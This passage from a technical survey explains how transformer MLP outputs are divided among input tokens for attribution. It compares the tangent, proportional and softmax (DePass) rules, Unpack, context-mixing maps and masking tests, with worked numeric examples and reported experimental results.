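They compared the two versions by deleting the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They used RoBERTa, replacing GELU with ReLU during fine-tuning. On short film-review sentences (SST-2), the drop grew from 48.9 with the ordinary bias part to 57.7 with the tokens' effect moved back out of it. On full-length reviews it grew from 81.6 to 87.1. In a translation model, where they deleted four tokens each time, it grew only from 67.0 to 68.0. Leaving token effects in the bias part can therefore make the token ranking noticeably worse, at least in classifiers. The test can't measure how much GELU's intercepts would add to the problem, since these models had none.

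### ΔLP, the change in log probability

To turn the parts into a measure of importance, Oh and Schuler subtract one token's part from the logits and see how much the probability of the next word changes. Let $y$ be the vector of logits for all words in the vocabulary and $y_{\leftarrow k}$ the part from token $k$. For a next word $w$,

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k(w) = \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(y)_w - \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(y - y_{\leftarrow k})_w.$$

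Suppose a model has only two words to choose from, with logits of 2 and 0, and token A contributed 1.5 to the first logit and nothing to the second. The first word's probability is then 0.881. Without A's contribution, the logits are 0.5 and 0 and its probability falls to 0.622, so A's ΔLP is 0.50 bits. If A had contributed 1.5 to both logits, its ΔLP would be zero, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

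A user can measure the importance of a longer word or phrase by subtracting the parts of its tokens all at once. If a predicted word consists of several tokens, their ΔLP values add up. All of this takes one forward pass with the parts kept separate.

Subtracting a token's part is not the same as deleting the token, because the frozen values and the bias part stay as they were with the token present. In the GELU example, subtracting A's part leaves −1.083 from B and −0.242 from the bias part, a total of −1.325, but a GELU neuron never outputs less than about −0.17. The proportional rule has the same weakness, since it would leave −0.841.

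### What the experiments with OPT-125M found

Oh and Schuler tested ΔLP on OPT-125M, the smallest model in a series with up to 175 billion parameters (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). They used the development sets of two English corpora, with 9,603 sentences from CoNLL-2012, which includes news, broadcasts, telephone conversations and other sources, and 1,700 from the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank.

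Oh and Schuler first compared ΔLP with average attention weights and with gradient norms. The correlations were weak on both corpora, though stronger for gradients than for attention. Attention weights agreed best with ΔLP in the first layer, where each position still holds mostly its own token. Oh and Schuler conclude that ΔLP measures something new, which is fair, but a weak correlation doesn't show which measure is better. Gradient norms also discard signs, which ΔLP keeps.

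For each of 162,882 predictions, the next experiment took the context word with the highest ΔLP and used regression to explain that value. Two predictors measured how much more often a pair of words occurs together than by chance, either side by side or in the same document. The others recorded whether the two words were linked by syntax or referred to the same thing. The table shows how much each predictor improved the fit, in log-likelihood, on its own and when added after the predictors above it.

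| Relation between the two words | On its own | After those above |
|---|---|---|
| Occur side by side | 6,151 | 6,151 |
| Occur in the same document | 5,076 | 3,195 |
| Syntactic dependency | 3,860 | 1,982 |
| Coreference | 239 | 26 |

Word association mattered most. For example, "wedding" helps to predict "groom". Association overlapped with about half of what syntax explained on its own and nearly all of what coreference explained. The highest ΔLP values tended to be larger when the context word was further away. The regression used only the top word for each prediction, so it explains the size of the top contribution but not why that word ranked first.

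Oh and Schuler then checked how often the word with the highest ΔLP was one that a linguist would link to the predicted word. The baseline for syntax was a random earlier word in the sentence, and the baseline for coreference was the most recent word with the same part of speech.

| Relation | Highest ΔLP (% correct) | Baseline (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All syntactic dependencies | 56.2 | 29.2 |
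| Adjective and noun | 82.6 | 36.0 |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4 | 22.0 |
| All coreference | 38.2 | 28.7 |
| Singular proper nouns | 61.2 | 23.2 |
| Personal pronouns | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Syntactic matches were mostly best where word pairs were strongly associated, although direct objects did well without much association. Proper nouns did well because texts often repeat them word for word. ΔLP did worse than the baseline for pronouns. Oh and Schuler suggest that apparent links between language models and grammar may largely reflect association and repetition.

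None of these experiments deleted words and reran the model, so they describe ΔLP more than they validate it. They also cover only one small model, OPT-125M. Mickus and Vázquez trained three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random seeds, and tracked the lengths and directions of the source, target and bias parts during training. On these measures, the three models were not significantly more alike than models trained on different sets of languages. Mickus and Vázquez didn't examine individual tokens, but their result is a reason not to generalise from one model.

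### OPT uses ReLU

Zhang and colleagues trained every OPT model with ReLU, and Hugging Face's *opt-125m / config.json* lists the same activation function for the smallest one. Every intercept in Oh and Schuler's experiments was therefore zero. DecompX would have given the same token parts if it had kept the biases separate, so the findings on association, syntax and coreference support the two rules equally. The experiments did not test the tangent rule with GELU, where the remainder is not zero and the signs can differ.

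The evidence from GELU models is indirect. The ordinary gradients that gave poor estimates in the test by Jafari and colleagues use tangent slopes. Baroni and colleagues found that such gradient estimates were no more accurate in a GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, and they suspect that other nonlinearities cause the errors. These could include the activation function and the attention softmax. The softmax would not cause errors in the tangent rule, which freezes the attention weights.

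## Crediting the tokens that activate a neuron

The tangent rule and the proportional rule both come from the shape of the activation function. Another approach treats the MLP as a lookup table and credits the tokens that caused each entry to be selected.

### The MLP as a lookup table

Let $w_n$ be the input weights of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ its output weights. Biases apart, the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n g(w_n \cdot x)\, v_n.$$

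A neuron's input weights act as a key that the vector $x$ may match. The activation is how strongly $x$ selects the neuron, and the output weights are the value that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Attention has a similar form, but an MLP's keys and values are fixed parameters, and its activations don't have to sum to one.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this view on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

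The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's output embeddings gives a ranking of possible next words. One neuron in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most. But even in the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the next word in a neuron's strongest example for only about 3.5% of neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value view, and compares these neurons with features found by a separately trained network.

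The tokens determine only how strongly the neuron weights its value $v_n$, not the value itself, so the credit should go to whatever produced the match $w_n \cdot x$. This often includes tokens other than the one at the neuron's own position. When Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from texts that strongly activated a neuron, deleting the last token had a larger effect than deleting the first, but this effect was weaker in the upper layers.

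The lookup view doesn't determine how to divide the credit when several tokens contribute to a match. The proportional rule is one way to divide it, and DePass uses another.

### The softmax rule

Hong and colleagues presented DePass, short for Decomposed Forward Pass, at NeurIPS 2025. Like DecompX, it carries one contribution vector per token through the model, with the attention weights and normalisation scales frozen. The two methods differ at the neurons: DecompX freezes the slope that multiplies a token's input, whereas DePass freezes the neuron's activation and divides it among the tokens.

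At each neuron, DePass first takes the dot product of every token's part with the neuron's key. If token $k$'s match is $z_k$, its share of the output is

$$\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}\; g(z).$$

The fractions come from a softmax over tokens, so they are positive and sum to one. DePass multiplies each token's share of the activation by the neuron's value vector, sums the results over all neurons, and adds the total to the token's existing part through the residual connection. After the last layer, the dot product of each token's part with a word's output vector gives that token's contribution to the word's logit.

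In the running example, token A supplies 2, token B supplies −1, and the neuron outputs 0.841. The softmax weights are 0.953 and 0.047, so A gets 0.801 and B gets 0.040. The softmax rule therefore gives B a small positive share even though B suppressed the neuron, whose output would have been 1.954 without it.

| Inputs from A and B | Output | Softmax rule: A, B | Proportional rule: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
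| 2 and −1 | 0.841 | 0.801, 0.040 | 1.683, −0.841 |
| 2 and −1.99 | 0.005 | 0.005, 0.000 | 1.008, −1.003 |
| 1 and −2 | −0.159 | −0.151, −0.008 | 0.159, −0.317 |

The second row shows the softmax rule's main advantage, which is that no token's share can exceed the output. When inputs nearly cancel, the proportional rule instead gives the tokens large opposite shares of an output close to zero, and these pairs can build up over thousands of neurons and dozens of layers. The softmax rule also works with activation functions that don't pass through the origin.

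However, the rule does not capture suppression. A token can get a negative score for a word only because a neuron's value lowers that word's logit, not because the token suppressed a neuron that would have raised it. In the third row, the rule also reverses the tokens' order. B pushed the neuron below zero, but A gets nearly all of the negative output because it had the better match.

### Dependence on scale and on the other tokens

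Hong and colleagues describe the softmax as heuristic and justify it by its results in token-removal tests. The lookup view doesn't require an exponential, and using one makes the shares depend on the scale of the inputs. If A and B supplied 1 and −0.5 instead of 2 and −1, B's weight would rise from 5% to 18%. With 4 and −2, it would fall to 0.2%. In all three cases, the proportional rule would give A twice the output and B the negative of the output.

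This matters because the method is ambiguous. The paper's formula computes the matches from the parts before normalisation, although the neuron's activation depends on the normalised vector. If normalisation multiplied every part by ten, the matches of 2 and −1 would be 0.2 and −0.1 before normalisation, and the softmax weights would be 57% and 43% instead of 95% and 5%.

A token that contributes nothing to a neuron also gets a share, because $e^0 = 1$. If the prompt had 98 more tokens that didn't affect the example neuron, A's share would fall from 0.801 to 0.059, and the added tokens would get 0.780 between them. Larger matches would reduce this effect, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. In a model whose positions attend only backwards, an implementation must also exclude later tokens from the softmax, or they would receive credit at positions they can't influence.

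An example from Hong and colleagues may show some of this. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's vectors as a small number of interpretable features, to find a climate change feature in Llama 3.1 8B. They then divided the feature's activation among the tokens of a sentence about climate and city planning. At the word "climate", the activation was 35.25, of which "climate" itself contributed 26.88. "The", "relationship" and "between" each contributed 1.48. The softmax rule's minimum share should give unrelated words equal amounts, though rounding could also have hidden small differences.

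Contribution vectors can also show when a feature is active mainly because of an earlier word. In this example, the feature's activation at the later word "environmental" was 7.47. DePass attributed 9.44 to the earlier word "climate" and −0.66 to "environmental" itself.

Because the softmax weights depend on every token's match, splitting a word into pieces changes its total share. In an example from Hong and colleagues, "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together, but "Catalonia" scores 6.38 when treated as one part from the start. The scores of all the words add up to about 26.2 in both cases, so the difference goes to other words. The proportional rule avoids this change in share if the biases stay separate.

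As with AbsDot, this dependence rules out using a single backward pass. Hong and colleagues note that limited memory can force a user to process components in groups, which takes longer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, with a dataset of questions about passages, a backward method took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452 seconds.

### The missing gate

Hong and colleagues describe an MLP with a single input projection followed by an activation function. But they tested DePass on Llama and Qwen models, which use SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). A SwiGLU neuron has both gate weights and value weights, and either could serve as the key.

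The paper's notation leaves it unclear which projection supplies the key in a gated MLP. Hong and colleagues label the key matrix $W_U$, the usual name for the projection that computes the value in a gated MLP, but they apply the activation function directly after this matrix, as a gated MLP does after the gate projection. They never discuss gating, and write that extending DePass to other architectures mainly means adapting to different normalisation layers and module names. The documentation for their code, TsinghuaC3I's *DePass Attribution Toolkit*, includes a demonstration on Llama and Qwen models with the softmax rule selected, but no explanation of which projection supplies the key.

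The choice can reverse an attribution. In the earlier SwiGLU example, token A supplies 2 to the gate, token B supplies 1 to the value, and the output is 1.762.

| Key | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights | 1.552 | 0.210 |
| Value weights | 0.474 | 1.288 |

Both divisions add up to the output, so checking the totals can't show which one the software uses. Anyone who reports DePass scores for a gated model should therefore state which division they used. One could also divide the credit equally between the two projections, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does by default.

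Gating also worsens the problem with negative outputs. A GELU neuron's output is never far below zero, but a SwiGLU neuron's output can be large and negative if the value is negative. If B had supplied −1 to the value, the output would have been −1.762. Using the gate weights as the key would credit A with −1.552, even though B's input made the output negative.

### Finding the source of misinformation

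Hong and colleagues also used DePass to find misleading words in a prompt. They gave models a false statement followed by a question, and trained linear classifiers to detect untruthful content from the models' internal vectors. An existing method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own vectors the classifiers flag. Hong and colleagues instead traced the flagged vectors back to the input and removed the tokens that had contributed most to the untruthful signal, taking out as many tokens as TACS did.

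The table gives the percentage of correct answers in selected cases. In CounterFact the models had to complete a factual statement, and in TruthfulQA they had to choose between two answers.

| Model and dataset | No added statement | False statement | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
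| Llama 3.1 70B, CounterFact | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 90.0 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better than TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. DePass probably did better because a false word affects the vectors of later words, so the position that looks untruthful isn't always where the falsehood came from. Hong and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment with other MLP rules, so it is stronger evidence for tracing vectors back to the input than for the softmax.

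### Passing credit backwards through the lookup

Chen, Plaat and van Stein's method, Unpack, starts from the prediction instead and traces credit back through attention heads and MLPs, treating both as the same kind of lookup.

Each component starts with credit equal to its direct contribution to the target word's logit. Unpack measures this logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, so that only differences between logits count.

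An MLP with credit $I$ first divides it among its neurons:

$$I_n = I\,\frac{g_n\,(v_n \cdot d)}{D}, \qquad g_n = g(w_n \cdot x).$$

At the start, $d$ is the direction that raises the target word's logit. At every earlier component, $d$ is the vector that component wrote. The denominator $D$ is the sum of the numerators $g_n\,(v_n \cdot d)$ over all neurons, subject to a floor.

Each neuron then passes its credit to the components that wrote its pre-activation. If an earlier component wrote the vector $c_k$ at this position, it receives

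$$I_n\,\frac{w_n \cdot c_k}{D'},$$

where $D'$ is the sum of $w_n \cdot c_k$ over those components, with the same floor. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the token embeddings. Chen and colleagues leave out the biases, and they freeze the standard deviation in layer normalisation.

Without the floor, the division at a neuron would be the proportional rule applied to components. The floor prevents large opposite shares. For contributions $r_k$, the denominator is

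$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_k r_k\Big|,\; 0.8\sum_k |r_k|\Big).$$

Suppose the 2 in the running example came from an attention head that read token A, and the −1 from token B's embedding. The contributions sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 3, so the floor raises the denominator to 2.4. If the neuron's credit is 0.841, the head gets 0.701 and B's embedding gets −0.350. B's share stays negative, as it would under the proportional rule. The absolute values of the shares add up to at most 1.25 times the credit.

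However, these two shares add up to only 0.350, so more than half of the neuron's credit is lost. Such losses may not be rare, because the floor takes effect whenever the opposing contributions make up more than a tenth of the total magnitude, long before the contributions nearly cancel. Chen and colleagues found that token rankings fell to chance without a floor, so it appears necessary, but the final scores don't account for the whole logit.

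A second weakness is that Unpack passes only a number from one component to the next, not a direction. Suppose one neuron in an early MLP writes $10c$ and another writes $d$, where $c$ and $d$ are orthogonal unit vectors, so the MLP outputs $10c + d$. A neuron in a later layer reads only the direction $d$ and passes credit back to this MLP. Unpack then divides the credit in proportion to each neuron's contribution to the MLP's whole output, so 99% goes to the neuron that wrote $10c$, even though it had no effect on the later neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this because its backward pass carries a gradient vector, which records the direction that mattered.

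Chen and colleagues used the output because dividing credit by the attention weights alone gave too much to the beginning-of-text token. That token often gets a lot of attention although it contributes little to the head's output. Comparing each entry with the component's output reduces this excess credit.

Unpack also records the routes that credit takes. For a prompt such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", one route in GPT-2 Small goes from the second "Bob" through the first layer's MLP to an attention head in the ninth layer. Contribution vectors would show how much of the logit came from "Bob", but not this route. Chen and colleagues define the method for MLPs with ReLU or GELU, so extending it to Llama or Qwen would again require a rule for the gate.

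### Queries, keys and values in attention

The lookup view of an MLP gives all the credit to whatever selected the values, whereas methods that freeze the attention weights, including DePass, credit only the values in attention.

Unpack removes this asymmetry by splitting the credit for each position a head reads equally among three branches. Suppose a head at position B reads position A, and this reading has a credit of 0.9.

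| Branch | What receives the credit | Amount | Continues at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The components that wrote the value vector read from A | 0.3 | Position A |
| Key | The components that made A match B's query | 0.3 | Position A |
| Query | The components that made B look for a match at A | 0.3 | Position B |

If each position still holds only its own token's embedding, token A gets 0.6 and token B gets 0.3. With frozen attention, A would get all 0.9. Like AttnLRP, Unpack can therefore credit a token for its effect on the attention weights.

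Hong and colleagues acknowledge that DePass misses this effect and leave it to future work, partly because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, so dividing it fully among tokens would require a term for every pair of tokens. Unpack avoids these pairwise terms by keeping the whole query fixed while it divides the key, and the whole key fixed while it divides the query.

The equal weights are a convention. By default, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* gives half of the credit to the value and a quarter each to the query and the key. With those weights, A in the example would still get more credit than B, 0.675 compared with 0.225.

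The query and key branches can also credit components that had no effect on the attention weights. Adding the same amount to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so a component that raises the scores of all positions by 5 doesn't change the attention pattern. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they measure how strongly one component influences another, by using only the variation in the first component's contribution across positions. But Unpack divides the raw scores when it passes credit backwards, so the component would still get credit for the 5. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax itself, so a uniform increase in the scores doesn't earn credit in this way.

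## How much MLPs change the map of token contributions

Researchers can use a rule for dividing a neuron's output among tokens to measure whether trained MLPs change the tokens' relative contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues made the main measurements, first posted in February 2023 and presented in final form at ICLR 2024. They found that MLPs change which positions contribute most, but that the components around the MLP undo much of the change.

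### Comparing maps before and after each component

Kobayashi and colleagues studied 13 language models on text from Wikipedia and SST-2. Eleven were masked language models (BERT and RoBERTa in several sizes), which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other two, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, predict the next word.

Each layer's map traces contributions from the vectors that entered that layer, not from the original tokens. Entry $(i, j)$ is the length of the part of the vector at position $i$ that came from the layer's input at position $j$. Each neuron's output is split using integrated gradients, which here amounts to the proportional rule with a separate part for the bias.

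They drew a new map after every component. In BERT, the maps show, in order, the output of the attention block, the MLP's output on its own, the sum after the residual connection, and the result of normalisation. GPT-2 has the same components but applies normalisation before the MLP.

To measure how much a component changed the map, they used 1 minus Spearman's correlation $\rho$ between the maps before and after it. Spearman's correlation compares only the ranks of the entries. If there are $n$ entries without ties, and $d$ is the change in an entry's rank,

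$$1 - \rho = \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 0 if the order stays the same, about 1 if the two orders are unrelated, and 2 if the order reverses. With five entries, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives 0.1, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.2.

| Component | BERT, average over layers | GPT-2, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

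In BERT, the MLP therefore changes the order about as much as two neighbouring swaps among five positions, a moderate change that leaves most of the order intact. Layer normalisation changes the map more in both models, because its learned scales stretch some entries of a vector and shrink others. In GPT-2, this normalisation comes before the MLP, so the figure of 0.38 doesn't depend on how one divides a neuron's output.

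Ranks don't show the size of a change. If an MLP raised the largest contribution from 60% to 95% of the total without changing the order, the measure would be 0. A map for a 100-token text in BERT also has 10,000 entries, most of them small, and reordering the small ones can raise the measure without affecting any position that matters much.

The figures could also depend on the rule used to divide a neuron's output among tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues checked this using Shapley values instead of integrated gradients, and the maps changed in a similar way. For the GELU neuron that receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B, Shapley values give A 1.48 and B −0.64, compared with 1.68 and −0.84 under the proportional rule. A's contribution is larger in magnitude than B's under both rules. They ran this check only on BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT, probably because an exact Shapley calculation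 has to consider every subset of the inputs.

The check doesn't cover the softmax rule, which can reverse the order of the tokens, as it did for the neuron with inputs of 1 and −2.

### Which pairs of tokens MLPs strengthen

Kobayashi and colleagues also looked at the pairs of tokens whose entries grew most when the vectors passed through an MLP. Many of these pairs were pieces of the same word, words in a compound, or parts of a name.

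A neuron that detects a pair of words would have this effect. Suppose a neuron at the position of "York" has a bias of −3 and receives 2 from "New" and 2 from "York". Its pre-activation is 1 and its output is 0.841, but with either word alone the pre-activation would be −1 and the output slightly negative. The proportional rule assigns 1.683 to each word and −2.524 to the bias. Before the MLP, the part from "York" is usually much longer than the part from "New" at this position, because the residual connection around attention preserves it. In this neuron's output the two words' parts are equal, so the entry linking "York" to "New" rises.

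This fits the lookup view, in which a neuron responds to a recognisable pattern in the text. The evidence for the linguistic categories is weaker, because only one author labelled the pairs and we don't know how often another reader would have labelled them differently.

Co-occurrence alone would be a simpler explanation than linguistic categories, but it poorly predicts which token pairs an MLP strengthens. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the growth of each pair's entry with how often the two tokens appear together, and found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.14. Squaring the highest correlation shows that co-occurrence accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in growth. This doesn't confirm that the linguistic categories are a good predictor.

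The result does not necessarily conflict with Oh and Schuler's finding that word association best explained the largest contributions in OPT-125M. They measured a word's contribution to a prediction through the whole model, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured what one MLP added to a map that attention had already shaped. Two strongly associated words could already have a large entry in that map before the MLP.

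### How the residual connection restores the order

The layer adds the MLP's output to the vector that bypasses the MLP. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, in most layers, the bypassing vector was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. The map of the sum therefore tends to look more like the map from before the MLP.

In the running example, the vector that enters the MLP at position B is $0.6a + 1.4b$. Suppose the MLP has a single neuron, which receives 2 from A and −1 from B and writes a vector of length 0.8 at right angles to both $a$ and $b$. Without normalisation, the vector that bypasses the MLP is then 2.3 times as long as the MLP's output.

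| | Token A | Token B | A's share of the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 0.60 | 1.40 | 30% |
| MLP output alone | 1.35 | 0.67 | 67% |
| After the residual connection | 1.47 | 1.55 | 49% |

The MLP reverses the order of A and B, and the residual connection restores it. The ranks are therefore the same in the first and last rows, even though A's share has risen from 30% to 49%. "Cancellation" here means that the ranking returns to roughly its earlier state, while the MLP's output remains part of the vector.

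### How normalisation shrinks a few large dimensions

Layer normalisation also reduces the MLP's effect by scaling down outlier dimensions, the few dimensions of a transformer's vectors with values far larger than the rest. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the learned normalisation weights for these dimensions are small.

Suppose token A's part has a length of 1 in the ordinary dimensions and an entry of 20 in an outlier dimension, while token B's part has a length of 2 and an entry of 1. Their full lengths are 20.0 and 2.2, so A appears to contribute much more. If normalisation multiplies the outlier dimension by 0.006 and leaves the others alone, the lengths become 1.01 and 2.00, and B's part is now longer. The example leaves out the subtraction of the mean and the division by the standard deviation.

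To see how much of the MLP's effect lay in such dimensions, Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% with the lowest normalisation weights (about eight of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base or GPT-2) and compared the maps again.

| MLP's average effect on the map | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Without the 1% with the lowest weights | 0.09 | 0.02 |

More than half of the effect disappears in BERT, and almost all of it in GPT-2. One reason is that the measure depends on vector length, which a few huge entries can dominate whatever happens in the other 760 dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues raised this objection when they designed ALTI. For GPT-2 in particular, the figure of 0.15 is a poor measure of how the MLP rearranges contributions in most of the vector.

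Much larger models have the same combination of large values and small weights. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found dimensions with unusually large values at most tokens in Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model they trained, the normalisation weight for one such dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most weights stayed close to 1.

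The function of these dimensions is less clear. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that they may act as flags, which would make them a signal about the text. Qiu and colleagues argue instead that they mainly rescale the other dimensions. For example, in a vector with 99 entries of 1 and one entry of 100, RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square, about 10, so the ordinary entries shrink from 1 to 0.1. The small weight then removes most of the large entry, so the outlier's main effect is to shrink the other entries.

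Their training experiments support this reading. In a model with 2 billion parameters, capping the values in the residual stream at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970, and capping them at 100 made training fail. The same dimensions are also large at nearly all tokens and for different inputs, so they are unlikely to carry information about particular words.

If Qiu and colleagues are right, contribution vectors miss most of what the outliers do, because the vectors are computed with the normalisation scale held fixed. After normalisation, the map shows an outlier entry close to zero but doesn't show how the outlier affected the other entries. A small remaining contribution in these dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the MLP's output there was unimportant.

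MLPs also appear to be the main source of a related kind of outlier, the massive activations that occur at only a few tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these activations faded in deeper layers when the MLP was removed from the layer where they emerge. They persisted, but changed in size, when the normalisation before the MLP was removed instead. Massive activations can also affect methods that leave out MLPs, such as GlobEnc, through the normalisation scales.

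### How far cancellation supports leaving MLPs out

These measurements give some support to methods such as GlobEnc, which follow only the bypass and the normalisation. Within a single layer, the bypassing vector is usually longer than the MLP's output, and normalisation suppresses the dimensions where the MLP changed the order most. Omitting the MLP may therefore make little difference to a rough ranking of positions in one layer of BERT or GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues also suggest that some of the processing in a layer may be redundant.

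The argument weakens over many layers because MLP outputs accumulate. Suppose, ignoring attention and normalisation, that each MLP's output is 0.4 times as long as the vector that bypasses it, and that the outputs are at right angles to the original vector and to one another. Each layer then multiplies the squared length of the vector by 1.16. After 12 layers the squared length is 5.9 times what it was, and the MLPs' combined output is 2.2 times as long as the original vector. Real outputs aren't all at right angles, so the total could be larger or smaller, but a small ratio in one layer doesn't imply a small effect across the model.

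The ratio also varies with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length of each sublayer's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped near the middle, especially for attention, and grew again in the last few layers. Part of the drop follows from the architecture. The residual stream gets longer as each layer adds to it, so an output of the same length changes it less in a later layer.

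The case for leaving out the MLPs would therefore be weaker in the first half of this model and in its last few layers than in the layers between. Ferrando and Voita's finding that the last MLP in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was highly important is consistent with this. But neither study divided the MLP's output among tokens, so the MLPs in these layers could have written long vectors without changing the tokens' relative contributions.

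Short outputs can also change the prediction a great deal, because a short vector that points towards one word's output vector can have more effect than a long one that points elsewhere. When Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the remaining layers' computations changed little, but the prediction at the current position depended on the skipped layers about as much as on earlier ones.

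The main gap in the 2023 measurements is that Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test whether the positions an MLP moved up the ranking affected the model's predictions more than those it moved down. Without that test, we can't tell whether a change of 0.21 makes the map more or less accurate.

### Including the MLP without dividing its output

A researcher can also put the MLP into a single-layer map without choosing a dividing rule. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced such a method, called Value Zeroing. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, it sets the value vector from $j$ to zero in every attention head, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer again. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's new output and its original output:

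$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}\big).$$

The method fixes only the attention weights. It passes the altered vector through the real MLP and both normalisations, so the neurons' slopes and the standard deviations can change.

The researchers tested the maps on sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of another word. For example, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" determines that the verb is "do" and not "does". They hid the verb and measured how much of the score at its position went to the cue. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must have used the cue.

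A map that covered only attention, the first residual connection and the first normalisation made it look as though BERT couldn't use the cue. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing scores did in every layer. Like the GlobEnc experiments, this suggests that a map which stops halfway through a layer can mislead. But the comparison doesn't isolate the MLP, because Value Zeroing also adds the second residual connection and the second normalisation, and it measures the effect of removing a vector instead of the length of a token's contribution.

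That last difference can change a ranking even when both methods include the same MLP. For the neuron that receives 2 from A and −1 from B, removing A's input lowers the output by 1.00, and removing B's raises it by 1.11. Removing B therefore has the larger effect, although A's share is twice as large under the proportional rule. Removal effects also don't generally add up to the output, so one can't carry them through the next layer as contribution vectors.

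### From nearby positions to original tokens

Each of these maps describes one layer. In the work of Kobayashi and colleagues, the pairs that MLPs strengthened, such as pieces of a word, are usually adjacent. But in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found that only the MLPs near the bottom of the model respond mostly to nearby text.

They chose 128 MLP neurons at random from each layer and ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. For each neuron, they took the 20 examples with the strongest activations of each sign and divided those activations among the input tokens, using the backward method with frozen coefficients. They then calculated how much of the attribution went to the eight preceding tokens.

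These eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three of the model's 32 layers. In later layers, more and more of the attribution went to tokens further back. The calculation leaves out the beginning-of-text token, so this shift is not simply an effect of that token.

This doesn't contradict the single-layer maps. A neuron in layer 20 may respond mainly to what attention has just read from the previous position, while the vector at that position holds information that earlier heads brought from a word 60 tokens back. A map of that layer attributes the response to the previous position, while an attribution to the original tokens traces it to the distant word.

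The attributions depend on the chosen rules, which include freezing the attention weights and splitting contributions equally between gate and value. The sample consists of each neuron's strongest activations, which may draw on different contexts than its ordinary activations do. Even so, the result shows why it is risky to infer what a neuron responds to from the words just before the position where it activates.

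An MLP's output can also affect later positions. Arora and colleagues calculated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the logit of the correct next token in 100 documents. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the one making the prediction, so its output had to pass through attention in a later layer to reach that position. A map of the first layer can show how the MLP changed the balance between tokens at the neuron's own position, but not how much of that change later reached the prediction.

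## Whether including MLPs better identifies the tokens a prediction depends on

Kobayashi and colleagues showed that MLPs reorder the contributions within a layer, but they did not show whether the new order is more faithful, meaning that it better reflects which tokens the model's output depends on. Researchers test faithfulness by altering the text, running the model again and measuring how much its output changes. The most direct evidence about MLPs comes from Modarressi and colleagues, who ran DecompX with and without its MLP step.

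### How masking tests work

A masking test hides the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the model should quickly lose confidence in its original answer. Modarressi and colleagues replace the top $K$% of tokens with BERT's mask token and average the fall in probability over $n$ texts:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(\hat y_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat y_i \mid \tilde x_i^{(K)})\Big].$$

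Here $\hat y_i$ is the label the model predicts for the full text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(K)}$ is the masked text. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the published scores are averages over several values of $K$.

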